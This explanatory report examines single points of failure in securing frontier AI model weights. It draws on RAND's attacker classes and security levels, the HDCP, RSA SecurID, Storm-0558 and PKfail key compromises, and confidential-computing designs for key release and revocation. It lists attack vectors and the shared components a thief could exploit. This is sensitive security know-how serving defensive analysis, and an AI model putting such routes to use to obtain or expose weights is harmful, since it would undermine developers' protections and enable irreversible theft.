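# Single points of failure in the security of frontier AI model weights

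## What model weights are and how one failure can expose them

Model weights are the learned numbers that hold an AI model's abilities. Training adjusts billions or trillions of these numbers until the model performs well enough, and the numbers are stored in a set of files. Anyone who has the files can run the model without its developer. The companies that develop the strongest current models, usually called frontier models, keep the files secret and sell access to the running model instead.

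A single point of failure is one component, secret or person whose compromise defeats all of a system's protections. For weights, it could be a stolen login, a flaw in a chip that every developer buys, a supplier to several AI companies, or an employee with too much access. These matter more for weights than for most company data because a model in use exists in many copies and the theft of any copy can't be undone.

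The thief also avoids nearly all of the model's cost. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words or so. Besides the weights, a thief needs only the computing power to run them and the model's architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit. RAND notes that it might be possible to infer the architecture from the weights.

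### Why the weights sit in so many places

A chip computes quickly only with numbers stored in its own memory. A large model is too big for one chip's memory, so developers split its weights across a small group of chips. One group can serve only a limited number of users at once, so a busy service runs many groups in parallel. Each group, called a replica, holds a complete copy of the weights.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, has 1.6 trillion weights saved in an 805-gigabyte file, which fits on a single machine with four chips. A service loads that file when it starts, when it adds replicas to meet rising demand, and when it replaces a failed machine. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that loads the weights into new replicas across a rack of machines in about a third of a second, compared with 87 seconds for the older method. DeepSeek publishes its weights,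 so nobody needs to guard these copies, but a developer with secret weights has the same reasons to want fast copying.

Training also creates copies of the weights. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a training program adjusts the weights according to the results. One pool of chips usually generates the attempts while another adjusts the weights, so updated weights must be sent to the first pool continually. The system in *FlashNext-RL* (2026) sends about 260 gigabytes to six copies of the model after every training step, and each update takes 15 to 18 seconds. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on a pair of coding models, describes a similar broadcast after every second step, to a pool with two to three times as many chips as the pool that sends the weights.

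Developers also back up a model during training so that a hardware failure doesn't force them to restart a run that lasts for months. When Meta trained a model on 16,000 chips, hardware failed roughly every 2.78 hours. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company behind TikTok makes these backups. Each machine saves its share of the model in ordinary memory and on disk, and sends a second copy to a machine in a different group, so the work survives if a whole group fails.

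Researchers also need trained models for experiments, and some customers run a model on their own premises. RAND lists five environments that a developer has to protect, each with its own staff, software and working practices: training, research, internal use, the public-facing service, and installations that another organisation operates.

RAND expected the large size of weight files to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. That is plausible at the edge of a data centre, where connections to the outside world are comparatively slow. Size helps much less inside the data centre, because engineers have worked to make a full copy take seconds.

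### Why a theft cannot be undone

Stolen model weights can't be revoked the way a leaked password can. When the owner changes a password, the old one stops working, because it was useful only for getting into a system the owner still controls. A readable copy of the weights is useful without access to the developer's systems, so changing logins or encryption keys after a theft protects only the copies that remain at the company. The developer can't patch the stolen copy, switch it off or find out how many further copies exist.

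The developer's safeguards are also weaker once the model is in someone else's hands. Many of them are part of the weights, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, and a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version. Weights that a developer publishes on purpose carry similar risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes those risks as spreading across borders irreversibly, and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove. Theft may be worse, because a developer that plans a release can test the model for misuse first and filter dangerous material out of its training data. Stolen weights might have had none of that preparation, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the people who hold them do not worry about lawsuits or reputation as a company would.

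Time does erode what a stolen model is worth commercially, because newer models overtake it. It doesn't reduce what the model can do.

It is hard to say how often this has happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though RAND counts at least one leading model that leaked irreversibly. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that weights are safe, because the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

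### Class breaks and common causes

A class break is a flaw or leaked secret that defeats every system of one kind, not just one system. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2016) popularised the term in *Class Breaks*, using hotel door locks as an example. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and success with one lock doesn't guarantee success with the next, even if the design is the same. With an electronic lock, someone can find a design flaw that yields a key card for every door. If that person publishes the attack software, people with no skill can open the doors too.

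Schneier compares this to insurance. Burglaries and house fires strike a few homes in a neighbourhood each year, while a flood or an earthquake hits all of them or none. Insurers can handle both kinds of risk but have to treat them differently, and Schneier thinks computers are moving many risks from the first kind to the second. He stresses that the comparison fails in one respect, because attackers, unlike floods, study the defences and look for the place where they would do the most damage.

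Engineers use a broader term, common-cause failure, for cases where several supposedly separate protections fail together because they share something. This can happen without an attacker. To decide how many spare machines ByteDance's training system should keep ready, Wan and colleagues assume that machines fail one at a time and independently, which matches their experience. For a job on 1,024 machines, this gives only four spares. In their tests, they had to add a separate case for a broken network switch, which takes out all 32 machines that share it.

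Replication is the standard protection against accidents, but it mostly doesn't help against attackers, as the computer scientist Fred Schneider (2007) explains in a draft textbook chapter on computer security. He considers systems that run several replicas of a program so that the working ones can outvote a faulty one. This design assumes that one replica's failure makes another's no more likely. That is reasonable for parts that wear out in separate buildings, but not for attacks, because an attack that worked on the first replica will probably work on the others when repeated.

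Fred Schneider's other objection applies even more directly to weights. He calls replication "antithetical to confidentiality", since every extra copy gives a thief another chance. Replication can keep a service running when some replicas fail, but stealing any one copy is enough to expose the secret.

### A worked example

Suppose that ten places hold the same weights, and that each has a 1% chance of a breach over some period. The percentages here are invented for illustration; no published breach rates exist that could replace them. If the breaches are independent, the chance that all ten places hold out is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or 90.4%. So the chance of losing the weights is

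1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%.

Storing more copies of a model's weights makes theft more likely but accidental loss less likely. If a hundred places each hold a copy, and each has an independent 1% chance of having it stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 63%. If ten places each have an independent 1% chance of accidentally destroying their copy, the developer loses the model for good only if all ten copies are destroyed. The chance of that is 0.01^10, which is effectively zero.

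Using different chips and software in each of the ten places would keep one class break from opening them all, but it would make losing the weights more likely. If all ten were identical and shared the same single flaw, they would all fall together or not at all, and the chance of losing the weights would be 1%, well below the 9.6% for ten places that fail independently. Ten different designs give a thief ten different sets of flaws to search, and a flaw in any one design is enough to steal the weights. After the first breach, breaches of the other nine add nothing to the developer's loss.

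Diversity between companies does help. If five companies each have their own model and a 1% chance of losing its weights, and their failures are independent, the chance that all five lose their weights is 0.01^5, or one in ten billion. If they all rely on the same component, and there is a 0.1% chance that it has a flaw that exposes all five models' weights, that chance rises to at least 0.1%, which is ten million times higher. The table keeps each company's total risk at 1% in both cases, so the only difference is whether they share the component.

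| Outcome | Independent failures | Shared flaw with a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One particular company loses its weights | 1% | 1% |
| At least one of the five does | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| All five do | 1 in 10 billion | at least 0.1% |

In the first row, a company that looks only at its own risk sees the same 1% either way, so it has little reason of its own to avoid the component that everyone else uses. The danger of the shared flaw is visible only to someone who looks at all five companies together, such as a government. In practice, the 0.1% would not stay fixed. Attackers will look harder for a flaw that opens five companies, because it is worth far more to them than a flaw that opens one.

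Diversity therefore limits how far one flaw spreads between companies, but it does not protect a weight file that is copied onto every serving machine. To protect that file, a developer needs fewer copies or more safeguards on each one.

A thief needs only one copy of the weights but has to get past every layer of defence around it. Two independent layers that each fail 1% of the time fail together only 0.01% of the time. But if one administrator's login can switch off both layers, that login is a single point of failure. If a thief has a 0.5% chance of obtaining it, the combined protection fails at least 0.5% of the time, which is at least fifty times as often as if the layers were independent.

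### RAND's attackers and security levels

How many obstacles are enough depends on who is trying. RAND's 2024 report, based largely on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, gave developers and policymakers a common vocabulary for this. It lists 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
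- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual routes to data or networks
- physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. RAND gives the example of a company with thorough security that has left an extra, less protected copy of the weights somewhere, which a thief would steal instead.

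The report then sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level to match each. The resource figures are upper limits for a single operation.

| Attacker | Typical case | People and time | Budget | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers in search of easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
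| OC3 | Criminal syndicates; insiders | Ten professionals, several months; insiders have far fewer resources but real access | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | SL5 |

The levels are cumulative, so SL4 includes everything in SL1 to SL3. Protection against insiders begins at SL3, and RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest risks to a company that has stopped at SL2. Eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably feasible only for state-level attackers, not for the three weaker classes. SL3 calls for two independent security layers, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. The layers need to be independent because eight layers behind one shared login would offer protection closer to that of a single layer.

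RAND also had its experts score how feasible each vector is for each class, from 1 to 5. These scores are rounded judgements about one operation against an average technology company, so they can't replace the percentages in the worked example. But the same logic applies. RAND points out that if many operations try the same thing, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than any single score suggests. It estimates that the most capable states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

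Later papers have adopted the scale. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses it to state its aim, a step from SL3 towards SL4. In RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues keep the five attacker classes and extend the scheme from weights to research ideas. They consider ideas harder to guard because ideas are held in people's heads and shared in conversation, while a company can keep its weights on a limited number of secured servers.

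RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but agreed less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The definitions reflect some of this doubt. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first draft from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from AI companies.

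## Incidents in which one stolen secret opened many systems

There is no well-documented theft of frontier model weights, so evidence about how much access one lost secret can give has to come from other parts of computing. Four cases have relatively good public records: the leak of a master key for protected video in 2010, the theft of login secrets from the security company RSA in 2011, the forged Microsoft logins of 2023, and the discovery in 2024 that computer makers had left a test key in finished products. The official accounts of these incidents don't cover AI, so any lesson for model weights is an inference.

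One theft can compromise many systems in several ways. A manufacturer may put the same secret in every device, so that a thief who extracts it from one device has it for all of them. A supplier may give each customer a different secret but keep copies in one central store, where a single break-in exposes every customer. Or many systems may trust the same signing key, in which case whoever holds the key can sign forgeries that all of them will accept.

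### HDCP: a master key behind every device

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video on the cable between two devices, such as a Blu-ray player and a television. Intel developed it, and manufacturers pay for a licence to use it. Each device also checks that the other has a licence, and this check depended on the master key.

*Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, explains how HDCP keys worked. Every device left the factory with a public key and a matching private key. When two devices connected, they swapped public keys, and each combined its own private key with the other's public key. Both calculations gave the same answer, which the devices then used to encrypt the video. This worked only if both private keys came from the same master key, which only the central licensing authority was meant to know.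 A device with an invented private key got a different answer and couldn't take part.

HDCP's design let any brand of player work with any brand of television without contacting a server, but it made every device's key depend on one master key. Anyone who knew the master key could calculate the private key of any device and make unlicensed devices that passed as genuine. HDCP therefore failed in much the same way as systems that put the same secret in every device, even though each HDCP device had its own private key.

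In September 2010 someone posted the master key on the internet. Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol* dates the first reports to 14 September and Intel's confirmation to 16 September. Intel spokesman Tom Waldrop told Fox News, in *HDTV Code Crack Is Real, Intel Confirms*, that the company had tested the numbers and found that device keys calculated from them worked with genuine ones. It is unclear how the key got out. It could have been stolen from the licensing authority, or someone could have reconstructed it from the keys in devices on sale. Researchers had shown in 2001 that a modest number of device keys was enough, because each one revealed a little about the master key.

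Intel did not say how many devices were exposed, but it said several hundred licensees would keep using the scheme, according to TechSpot. Changing the master key was impractical because a device with a key from a new master could not have connected to the players and televisions already in people's homes. Blocking individual stolen keys, the usual remedy, doesn't help either once anyone can calculate new ones.

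Intel relied on the law instead. Waldrop argued that misuse would require manufacturing a chip at considerable expense, and that Intel had legal remedies against anyone who did so. The Princeton post also expected little to change for consumers, because mainstream manufacturers would probably keep taking licences. The licensing business did survive, and Digital Content Protection's *HDCP License Agreement* (2024) dates from more than thirteen years after the leak. Legal remedies are less useful for protecting model weights, because a stolen model can be run in private, whereas unlicensed televisions have to be sold in public.

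### RSA SecurID: a central store of login secrets

A SecurID token is a small device that shows a login code, which changes every minute or so. An employee types in the code as well as a password, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to get in. The token calculates its codes from a secret stored inside it, and the employer's server needs the same secret to check them. The employer relies on that secret to confirm that the person logging in has that particular token.

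Since every token has a different secret, taking one apart should expose only one employee. The thieves got round this by breaking into RSA, the tokens' supplier. In an open letter on 17 March 2011, RSA told customers that attackers had extracted "certain information" related to SecurID, without saying what it was. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents, later described the stolen material as secret keys used to generate the codes. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), which covers the RSA theft in passing, says that tens of millions of people used the tokens at the time, but not how many of their keys the thieves took.

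RSA noticed the attack while it was still under way, which is unusual. In *Written Testimony* to a US House committee, RSA's executive chairman, Art Coviello (2011), cited a Verizon study in which 86% of victims had learned of a breach from somebody else. Early detection let RSA warn its customers quickly but did not stop the attackers from taking the data.

At first RSA did not offer to replace the tokens. In its letter, RSA said it was confident that the stolen information could not support a successful direct attack on a customer, though it might weaken the tokens as part of a broader attack. In *Required Actions for SecurID Installations*, a note that accompanied the letter, RSA urged customers to strengthen their systems immediately. On 2 June RSA confirmed that someone had used the stolen data in an attempted attack on Lockheed Martin, a large US defence contractor, according to ITPro's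 *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011). RSA offered new tokens on 6 June, 81 days after the first letter.

Accounts differ on which customers could get replacement tokens. ITPro described the offer as being for customers with intellectual property and corporate networks to protect. *RSA Security offers to replace SecurID tokens* (2011) reports that Coviello told the Wall Street Journal RSA would replace tokens for "virtually every customer we have". Ullrich (2011), of the SANS Technology Institute, a security training college, also understood the offer to cover every customer. He noted that RSA had not said how long replacement would take.

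RSA's parent company, EMC (2011), recorded a special charge of $66.3 million for the incident in the second quarter of that year, equal to about a third of the RSA division's revenue for the quarter. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the money went on replacement tokens and on monitoring transactions for corporate customers. The division's revenue had still grown by 13% in a year, so there was no sign of customers leaving in large numbers. By October, Coviello knew of only one organisation that attackers had targeted using the stolen information, and it had reported that the attack failed.

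### Storm-0558: a signing key for other people's mailboxes

Cloud services also use the word "token", but for a piece of data that shows who has logged in. When someone logs in to Outlook, Microsoft's identity system issues a token and signs it with a key. The mail service then checks the signature without requiring the password again. Every login therefore depends on the key, and someone who steals it can create a valid token in another person's name.

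In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used one stolen Microsoft key, created in 2016, to get into email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts around the world. The Cyber Safety Review Board links the group to the Chinese government. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, and it had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

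The group could have taken much more. The Board concluded that the key could open essentially any account in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. It could also have opened other applications that relied on Microsoft to check logins. Microsoft believes the group chose its targets selectively to reduce the risk of detection.

Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. But staff changed the consumer system's keys by hand, and they stopped changing them altogether that year after a major outage linked to the process. Microsoft had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active. The key was meant to work only for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, but a flaw in how Exchange Online checked tokens let it work for business and government accounts too.

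The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the forgeries in mid-June 2023, because its security staff had written their own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert, called "Big Yellow Taxi", used a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. Few if any of the other victims had paid for it. The Board recommended that cloud providers stop charging extra for such security logs.

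The State Department contacted Microsoft on 16 June, and Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June. The Board's chronology is slightly odd, since it dates Microsoft's discovery of the forged tokens to 26 June, two days after it invalidated the key. By 3 July Microsoft had also fixed the flaw and replaced other signing keys. Almost as soon as the key stopped working, Microsoft saw the group turn to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. Invalidation also made the investigation easier, because Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with the key and any further use of it had to be the group's.

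When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. Its investigators had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key when Microsoft created it and that the adversary had a quantum computer. In September 2023 the company had published what it called the most probable explanation, that the key had ended up in a file saved after a system crash. It then found no such file containing the key, and took six months to correct the statement. It also couldn't rule out that the group had taken other keys. The Board considered an unexplained loss far more serious than an explained one, because the company can't tell whether it has fixed the weakness.

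The Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Many of its technical recommendations aim to make any single key matter less:

- a separate key for each customer, so that a stolen key opens fewer accounts
- automatic replacement of keys, for example every month, so that a stolen key soon stops working
- a record of every token issued, so that the provider can reject tokens it never issued
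- isolated storage for keys, with logs of all access that the provider keeps for at least two years after a key expires

Each of the practices for keys and tokens was already in use at one or more major cloud providers. Oracle, for instance, required every customer to have its own pair of keys, and Google recorded each credential in a database when issuing it.

The Board wants each provider to check tokens with the same software library in every service, even though a flaw in that library would affect all of them at once. Microsoft's services had used a variety of libraries. That variety did not protect Microsoft, because the group needed only one service with a faulty check, and it made the repair slower and more complicated.

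Google's threat analysts linked the group behind the SecurID theft to at least one entity tied to Storm-0558. If they are right, the same people twice went after secrets that large numbers of logins depended on.

### PKfail: a test key in finished computers

When a computer starts up, Secure Boot allows only software with a trusted signature to run. This keeps out malicious programs that would otherwise load before the operating system and its defences. Secure Boot depends on a signing key called the Platform Key, and whoever holds the private half can decide which software the computer will trust.

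A computer maker should create its own Platform Key and guard it. Many makers instead shipped products with test keys, including keys from AMI, which supplies firmware, the built-in software that starts a computer. The certificates on these keys carried the words "DO NOT TRUST". According to TechSpot, one of the keys leaked in 2022 on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The computers held only the public half, so PKfail, like the Microsoft case, involved a signing key that many systems trusted, not a secret inside each machine.

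The leaked key affected more than 200 computer models, TechSpot reported. Binarly, the security company that discovered the problem, found 22 untrusted keys in almost 900 models, with firmware released between May 2012 and June 2024, according to Candid.Technology. The larger figure includes models with any test key that makers should not have shipped, whether or not the key's private half is known to have leaked.

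More than 10% of the firmware in Binarly's own collection had one of these keys. Binarly (2024) also found untrusted keys in 791 (7.8%) of the 10,095 firmware files that people submitted for checking after the announcement. (Its slides give 8.5%, which doesn't match the counts.) People who submit firmware may already suspect a problem, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate for all computers. None of the figures measures how many machines were at risk.

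Binarly found the problem in early 2024, when its researchers came across a suspicious key while adding a feature to their firmware scanner. No attack had drawn attention to it. TechSpot, however, says they had first seen the leaked key in January 2023. They told CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates fixes for software flaws, on 17 April 2024 and went public on 24 July. By then the key had been available online for about two years.

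Replacing the key is slow because no single company controls the affected machines. CERT/CC advises owners to install the latest firmware from their computer's maker, and Microsoft and its partners have published a tool that replaces the key. Each maker has to prepare updates for its own models, and then someone has to install them. An old machine may never get an update if its maker has stopped issuing them.

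Leaked keys for Intel Boot Guard, a related protection, are even harder to deal with. Boot Guard checks the firmware against a value that the manufacturer fuses into the hardware. This value can't be changed, so computers remain vulnerable to a key leak from years ago (Binarly, 2025).

### Who has to act to replace a secret

Microsoft could retire its key within days because it ran the systems that accepted the key. The other secrets were in customers' equipment, and replacing them took longer as more people had to take part.

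| Secret | Who first noticed | Who had to act | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDCP master key | The public, after someone posted it | Every owner of a player or television | No practical replacement in existing devices |
| SecurID login secrets | RSA, during the attack | RSA and its customers, token by token | Offer after 81 days; no timetable given |
| Microsoft's 2016 signing key | The State Department, a customer | Microsoft | Eight days from the customer's warning |
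| PKfail test keys | Binarly, an outside company | Each computer maker, then each owner | No end date; depends on each update |

Even when every device had a different secret, one theft could compromise many devices if the secrets had a common origin or storage place that a thief could reach. HDCP devices each had their own keys, but the keys were all generated from one master key. SecurID tokens also had their own secrets, but RSA held copies of them.

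### How far the cases apply to model weights

The three patterns have counterparts in RAND's 2024 report on weights, though only at the level of architecture. The weight file is a secret that a developer copies into many machines, and RAND is concerned about poorly protected extra copies. Stolen login secrets, as in the SecurID case, belong with what RAND calls compromising existing credentials. A stolen signing key fits best under undermining the access control system, since the thief can issue valid permissions without stealing anybody's password. A developer's exposure depends on how many of the supposedly independent barriers around its weights one stolen secret would open.

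In the Storm-0558 case, model weights correspond to the stolen emails, not to the key. Microsoft could invalidate the key and shut the group out, but it could not get back the 60,000 emails taken from the State Department. A developer that replaces a stolen login key may likewise act too late to prevent the theft of its weights. Microsoft's key remained valid for eight days after the first warning.

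Known damage in these cases also stayed well below what the secrets made possible, partly because some of the secrets were of limited use alone. An attacker with SecurID codes also needs a password, and the PKfail key helps only someone who can already put software on the computer. An AI developer may be similarly protected, because an attacker with a forged login would still have to reach the servers that hold the weights, and those servers, unlike a mail service, need not be open to the internet.

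The damage was also limited because Storm-0558 wanted only particular people's mail and left most mailboxes alone. An AI developer can't count on that kind of restraint, because a thief who wants only a model can be just as selective and still take everything of value.

Most of these cases also came to light in ways that a theft of weights might not. The HDCP and PKfail keys were on the open internet, and Storm-0558 kept returning to the same mailboxes until a customer noticed. Someone stealing weights could copy the file once, keep it private and never use the stolen key again.

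## Giving each device its own key

The HDCP leak and the SecurID theft exposed many devices because the devices' secrets came from one master key or were stored in one place. Chip-makers now offer protection that starts with a separate secret in each chip. The AI developer encrypts its weights, and a key service releases the decryption key only to machines that can prove they have an approved chip and approved software. Someone who extracts one chip's secret learns nothing about the secrets in the others.

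Two public designs apply this to AI models. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the frontier AI developer Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now called Irregular), sets out principles for running a model without exposing its weights to the company that owns the machines. In 2026 the chip-maker NVIDIA published a more detailed design for AI companies that want to install a secret model on a customer's machines.

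Both designs rely on confidential computing, which runs a program in a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator should not be able to read. Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or network, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing aims to protect them during the calculation as well.

### The chip's secret and its certificate

The maker puts a private key into each chip at the factory. The chip uses it to sign statements about itself, as elsiejang1 explains in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a survey from early 2026. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but they also need to know that the public key belongs to a real chip. The maker confirms this by signing a certificate for the public key.

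Makers usually divide certificate signing among several keys. For the switch trays that connect chips in a rack, NVIDIA (2026) describes a chain with four levels. A root key signs the certificate for an intermediate key, which NVIDIA keeps at its headquarters. The intermediate key signs the certificate for a signing key at each manufacturing facility, and the facility's key signs the certificates for individual devices. A customer checks a device by following the signatures up to the root, so the root's public key is enough to check every device.

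Unlike HDCP's master key, a root key only signs certificates and does not generate the devices' own keys. Someone who stole it would not learn the secret in any existing chip, but could create certificates for fake chips that every customer's checks would accept.

### Proving what a machine is running

A genuine chip could still run a program that copies the weights to a thief, so the machine also has to prove what software it is running. As the machine starts up, its hardware calculates short fingerprints of the software's code, called measurements. Any change to the code changes its fingerprint. The hardware then signs the measurements to produce an attestation.

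In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a checking service called the verifier sends the machine a new random number. The machine has to include this number in its signed evidence, or attestation, so a thief can't record an old one and resend it. The verifier compares the measurements with a list of approved values. It rejects unexpected firmware, disabled security features and withdrawn certificates, among other things.

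The evidence has to cover both the machine's main processor (CPU) and its AI chip, usually a graphics processor (GPU). The weights normally pass through the CPU on their way to the GPU, and a weakness in either could expose them. Intel, whose attestation service can check both together, warns that evidence from the GPU alone is not a complete solution.

### Releasing the key to the weights

The developer encrypts the weights before it sends them anywhere. The encrypted file can then sit in ordinary cloud storage, because it is useless without the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a machine obtains that key:

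1. The key service holds the decryption key for the weights.
2. The program in the protected area opens an encrypted connection to the key service.
3. The program sends its attestation, which includes a temporary public key that it has just created.
4. The key service checks the attestation, encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back.

Only the program in the protected area has the private key that can decrypt the reply. The rest of the machine carries the messages, but even an administrator with full control of the operating system should see only encrypted data. The program then decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering users' requests.

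With this design, a thief can no longer steal the weights just by copying a file or taking over an administrator's account on one of the machines. The thief has to break into the protected area or get the key service to release the key, so the location of that service matters.

The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient choice. But a thief who takes over the developer's administrator account with that provider can change the rules on who may decrypt the weights, and then no longer needs an approved chip. The developer can instead run its own key service on a separate machine. It then no longer has to trust the provider, but it has to build a secure key service and check attestations correctly, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider both difficult.

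The strictest option puts the key service inside the protected area, so the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, effectively require this, because RAND wants the hardware to generate the key and store it where nobody can take it out. However, some protected areas have no permanent storage, so they would lose the key at every restart.

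### Excluding a compromised device

If a developer learns that someone has extracted one chip's secret, it can tell the key service to refuse that chip. The other chips keep working with the secrets they already have.

The key service can also make approval temporary. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* treats the release of a key like a lease that expires when a machine can no longer show that it is in an approved state. Microsoft points out that this is harder at sites without an internet connection, which can't receive a live order to cut a device off.

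Makers of disc players faced the same problem, because a player may never go online. The film industry needed discs that millions of players could read but that players known to be compromised could not. In *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (2001), Naor, Naor and Lotspiech proposed an efficient solution, the subset-difference scheme. The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which protects Blu-ray discs, uses this scheme.

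The disc's publisher encrypts the film with a content key and then has to get that key to every permitted player. It encrypts the content key several times, each time for a different group of players, and puts these encrypted copies, called headers here, on the disc. The simplest approach is to give each player its own key and write one header per player, but a disc would then need a million headers for a million players.

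The scheme places the players at the ends of a tree's branches, which split in two at each level. Each group consists of all the players on one branch except those on a smaller branch within it. If there are eight players and the publisher wants to exclude numbers 3 and 6, it needs only two headers, one for players 1 to 4 except 3 and one for players 5 to 8 except 6. To exclude a single player, it needs one header, encrypted with a key that every other player can work out.

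With about a million players, each one belongs to millions of these groups. A player stores a small number of secrets from which it can calculate its groups' keys, instead of storing every key. The calculation works only down the tree, so a player can't calculate the keys for groups that exclude it.

For *n* devices, of which the publisher excludes *r*, the scheme needs

keys in each device = ½(log₂ *n*)² + ½ log₂ *n* + 1

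headers ≤ 2*r* − 1.

With 2^20 devices (1,048,576), log₂ *n* is 20, so each device stores 200 + 10 + 1 = 211 keys. Each device belongs to 20 nested branches, which hold 2, 4, 8 and so on up to all 2^20 devices. It stores one key for the smallest branch, two for the next and so on up to 20 for the whole tree. These add up to 210, and one more key covers the case in which the publisher excludes nobody.

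Excluding 100 of these devices takes at most 199 headers. The same paper describes a simpler scheme, Complete Subtree, in which every group is a whole branch. It needs fewer keys in each device but many more headers.

| Method | Keys in each device | Headers needed to exclude 100 of 2^20 devices |
|---|---|---|
| A separate header for each permitted device | 1 | 1,048,476 |
| Complete Subtree | 21 | At most 1,335 |
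| Subset-difference | 211 | At most 199 |

The limit on headers depends only on how many devices the publisher excludes, not on how many exist. With two billion devices, each would hold 497 keys under the formula, and excluding 100 devices would still take at most 199 headers. The number is usually lower. In simulations, Naor and colleagues needed about 1.25 headers for each excluded device, and AACS LA (2019), the body that licenses AACS, gives an average of 1.28. Excluded devices can't get round the scheme by pooling their keys, however many cooperate.

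Space on the disc mattered at the time. An earlier system for DVD Audio set aside 3 megabytes for this data, enough to exclude about 10,000 devices. Naor and colleagues calculated that their scheme could exclude 250,000 in the same space.

AACS LA allows several devices to use the same set of AACS keys, subject to the licence. Excluding one of these devices then excludes all of them, so sharing keys makes exclusion less precise.

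The NVIDIA design and the one from Pattern Labs and Anthropic use an online key service, so they do not need a tree. A tree scheme could help a developer send encrypted model updates to many disconnected sites, but a machine would then open each update without the developer first checking a fresh attestation from it.

### Why revocation can't recover the weights

Excluding a device protects only what the developer sends later. In AACS, new discs carry headers that leave out the excluded player, but the headers on older discs still include it, so it can still play those discs. Similarly, a key service can refuse to give a compromised machine the key to the next model, but neither a refusal nor an expired lease affects readable weights that a thief has already copied.

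Copies that are still encrypted also carry some risk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief could keep an encrypted file for years, hoping to steal the key or break the encryption later. Changing the key doesn't help, because the thief's copy still opens with the old one.

The other limit is that every approved machine ends up with the same weights, so a failure at any one of them is enough to expose the weights, even if each machine has its own key. In the earlier example of ten places that fail independently, giving each place its own key would leave the chance of losing the weights at 9.6%.

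Per-device keys help more when machines hold different models. A thief who extracts one chip's secret can impersonate only that chip, and each developer's key service can limit the chip to the models it needs. Per-device keys therefore make it less likely that several companies lose their weights at once, but do much less to stop one company from losing its own.

The weights would be safer if machines never had to decrypt them. Homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted numbers, could make that possible. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for large AI models, but Ganji (2025) argues in *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators* that such methods can scale, although they are resource-intensive. She also warns that someone with physical access to a chip may still be able to learn about a model from how the chip behaves while it processes encrypted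 data.

### What remains central

Each chip has its own secret, but all the chips depend on a small number of shared keys, lists and services. A thief who controlled any of these shared parts could get past the checks without extracting a secret from a chip.

| Shared component | Who depends on it | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's root key | Every customer who checks the maker's chips | Make fake chips pass as genuine |
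| A factory's signing key | Everyone who uses chips from that factory | Make fake chips pass as that factory's |
| The list of approved software | Every machine that the verifier checks | Get malicious software approved |
| The system that builds the protected program | Every machine that runs the program | Hide a way to copy the weights inside approved software |
| The key-release service | Every copy of the weights that its keys protect | Release the key to an unapproved machine |

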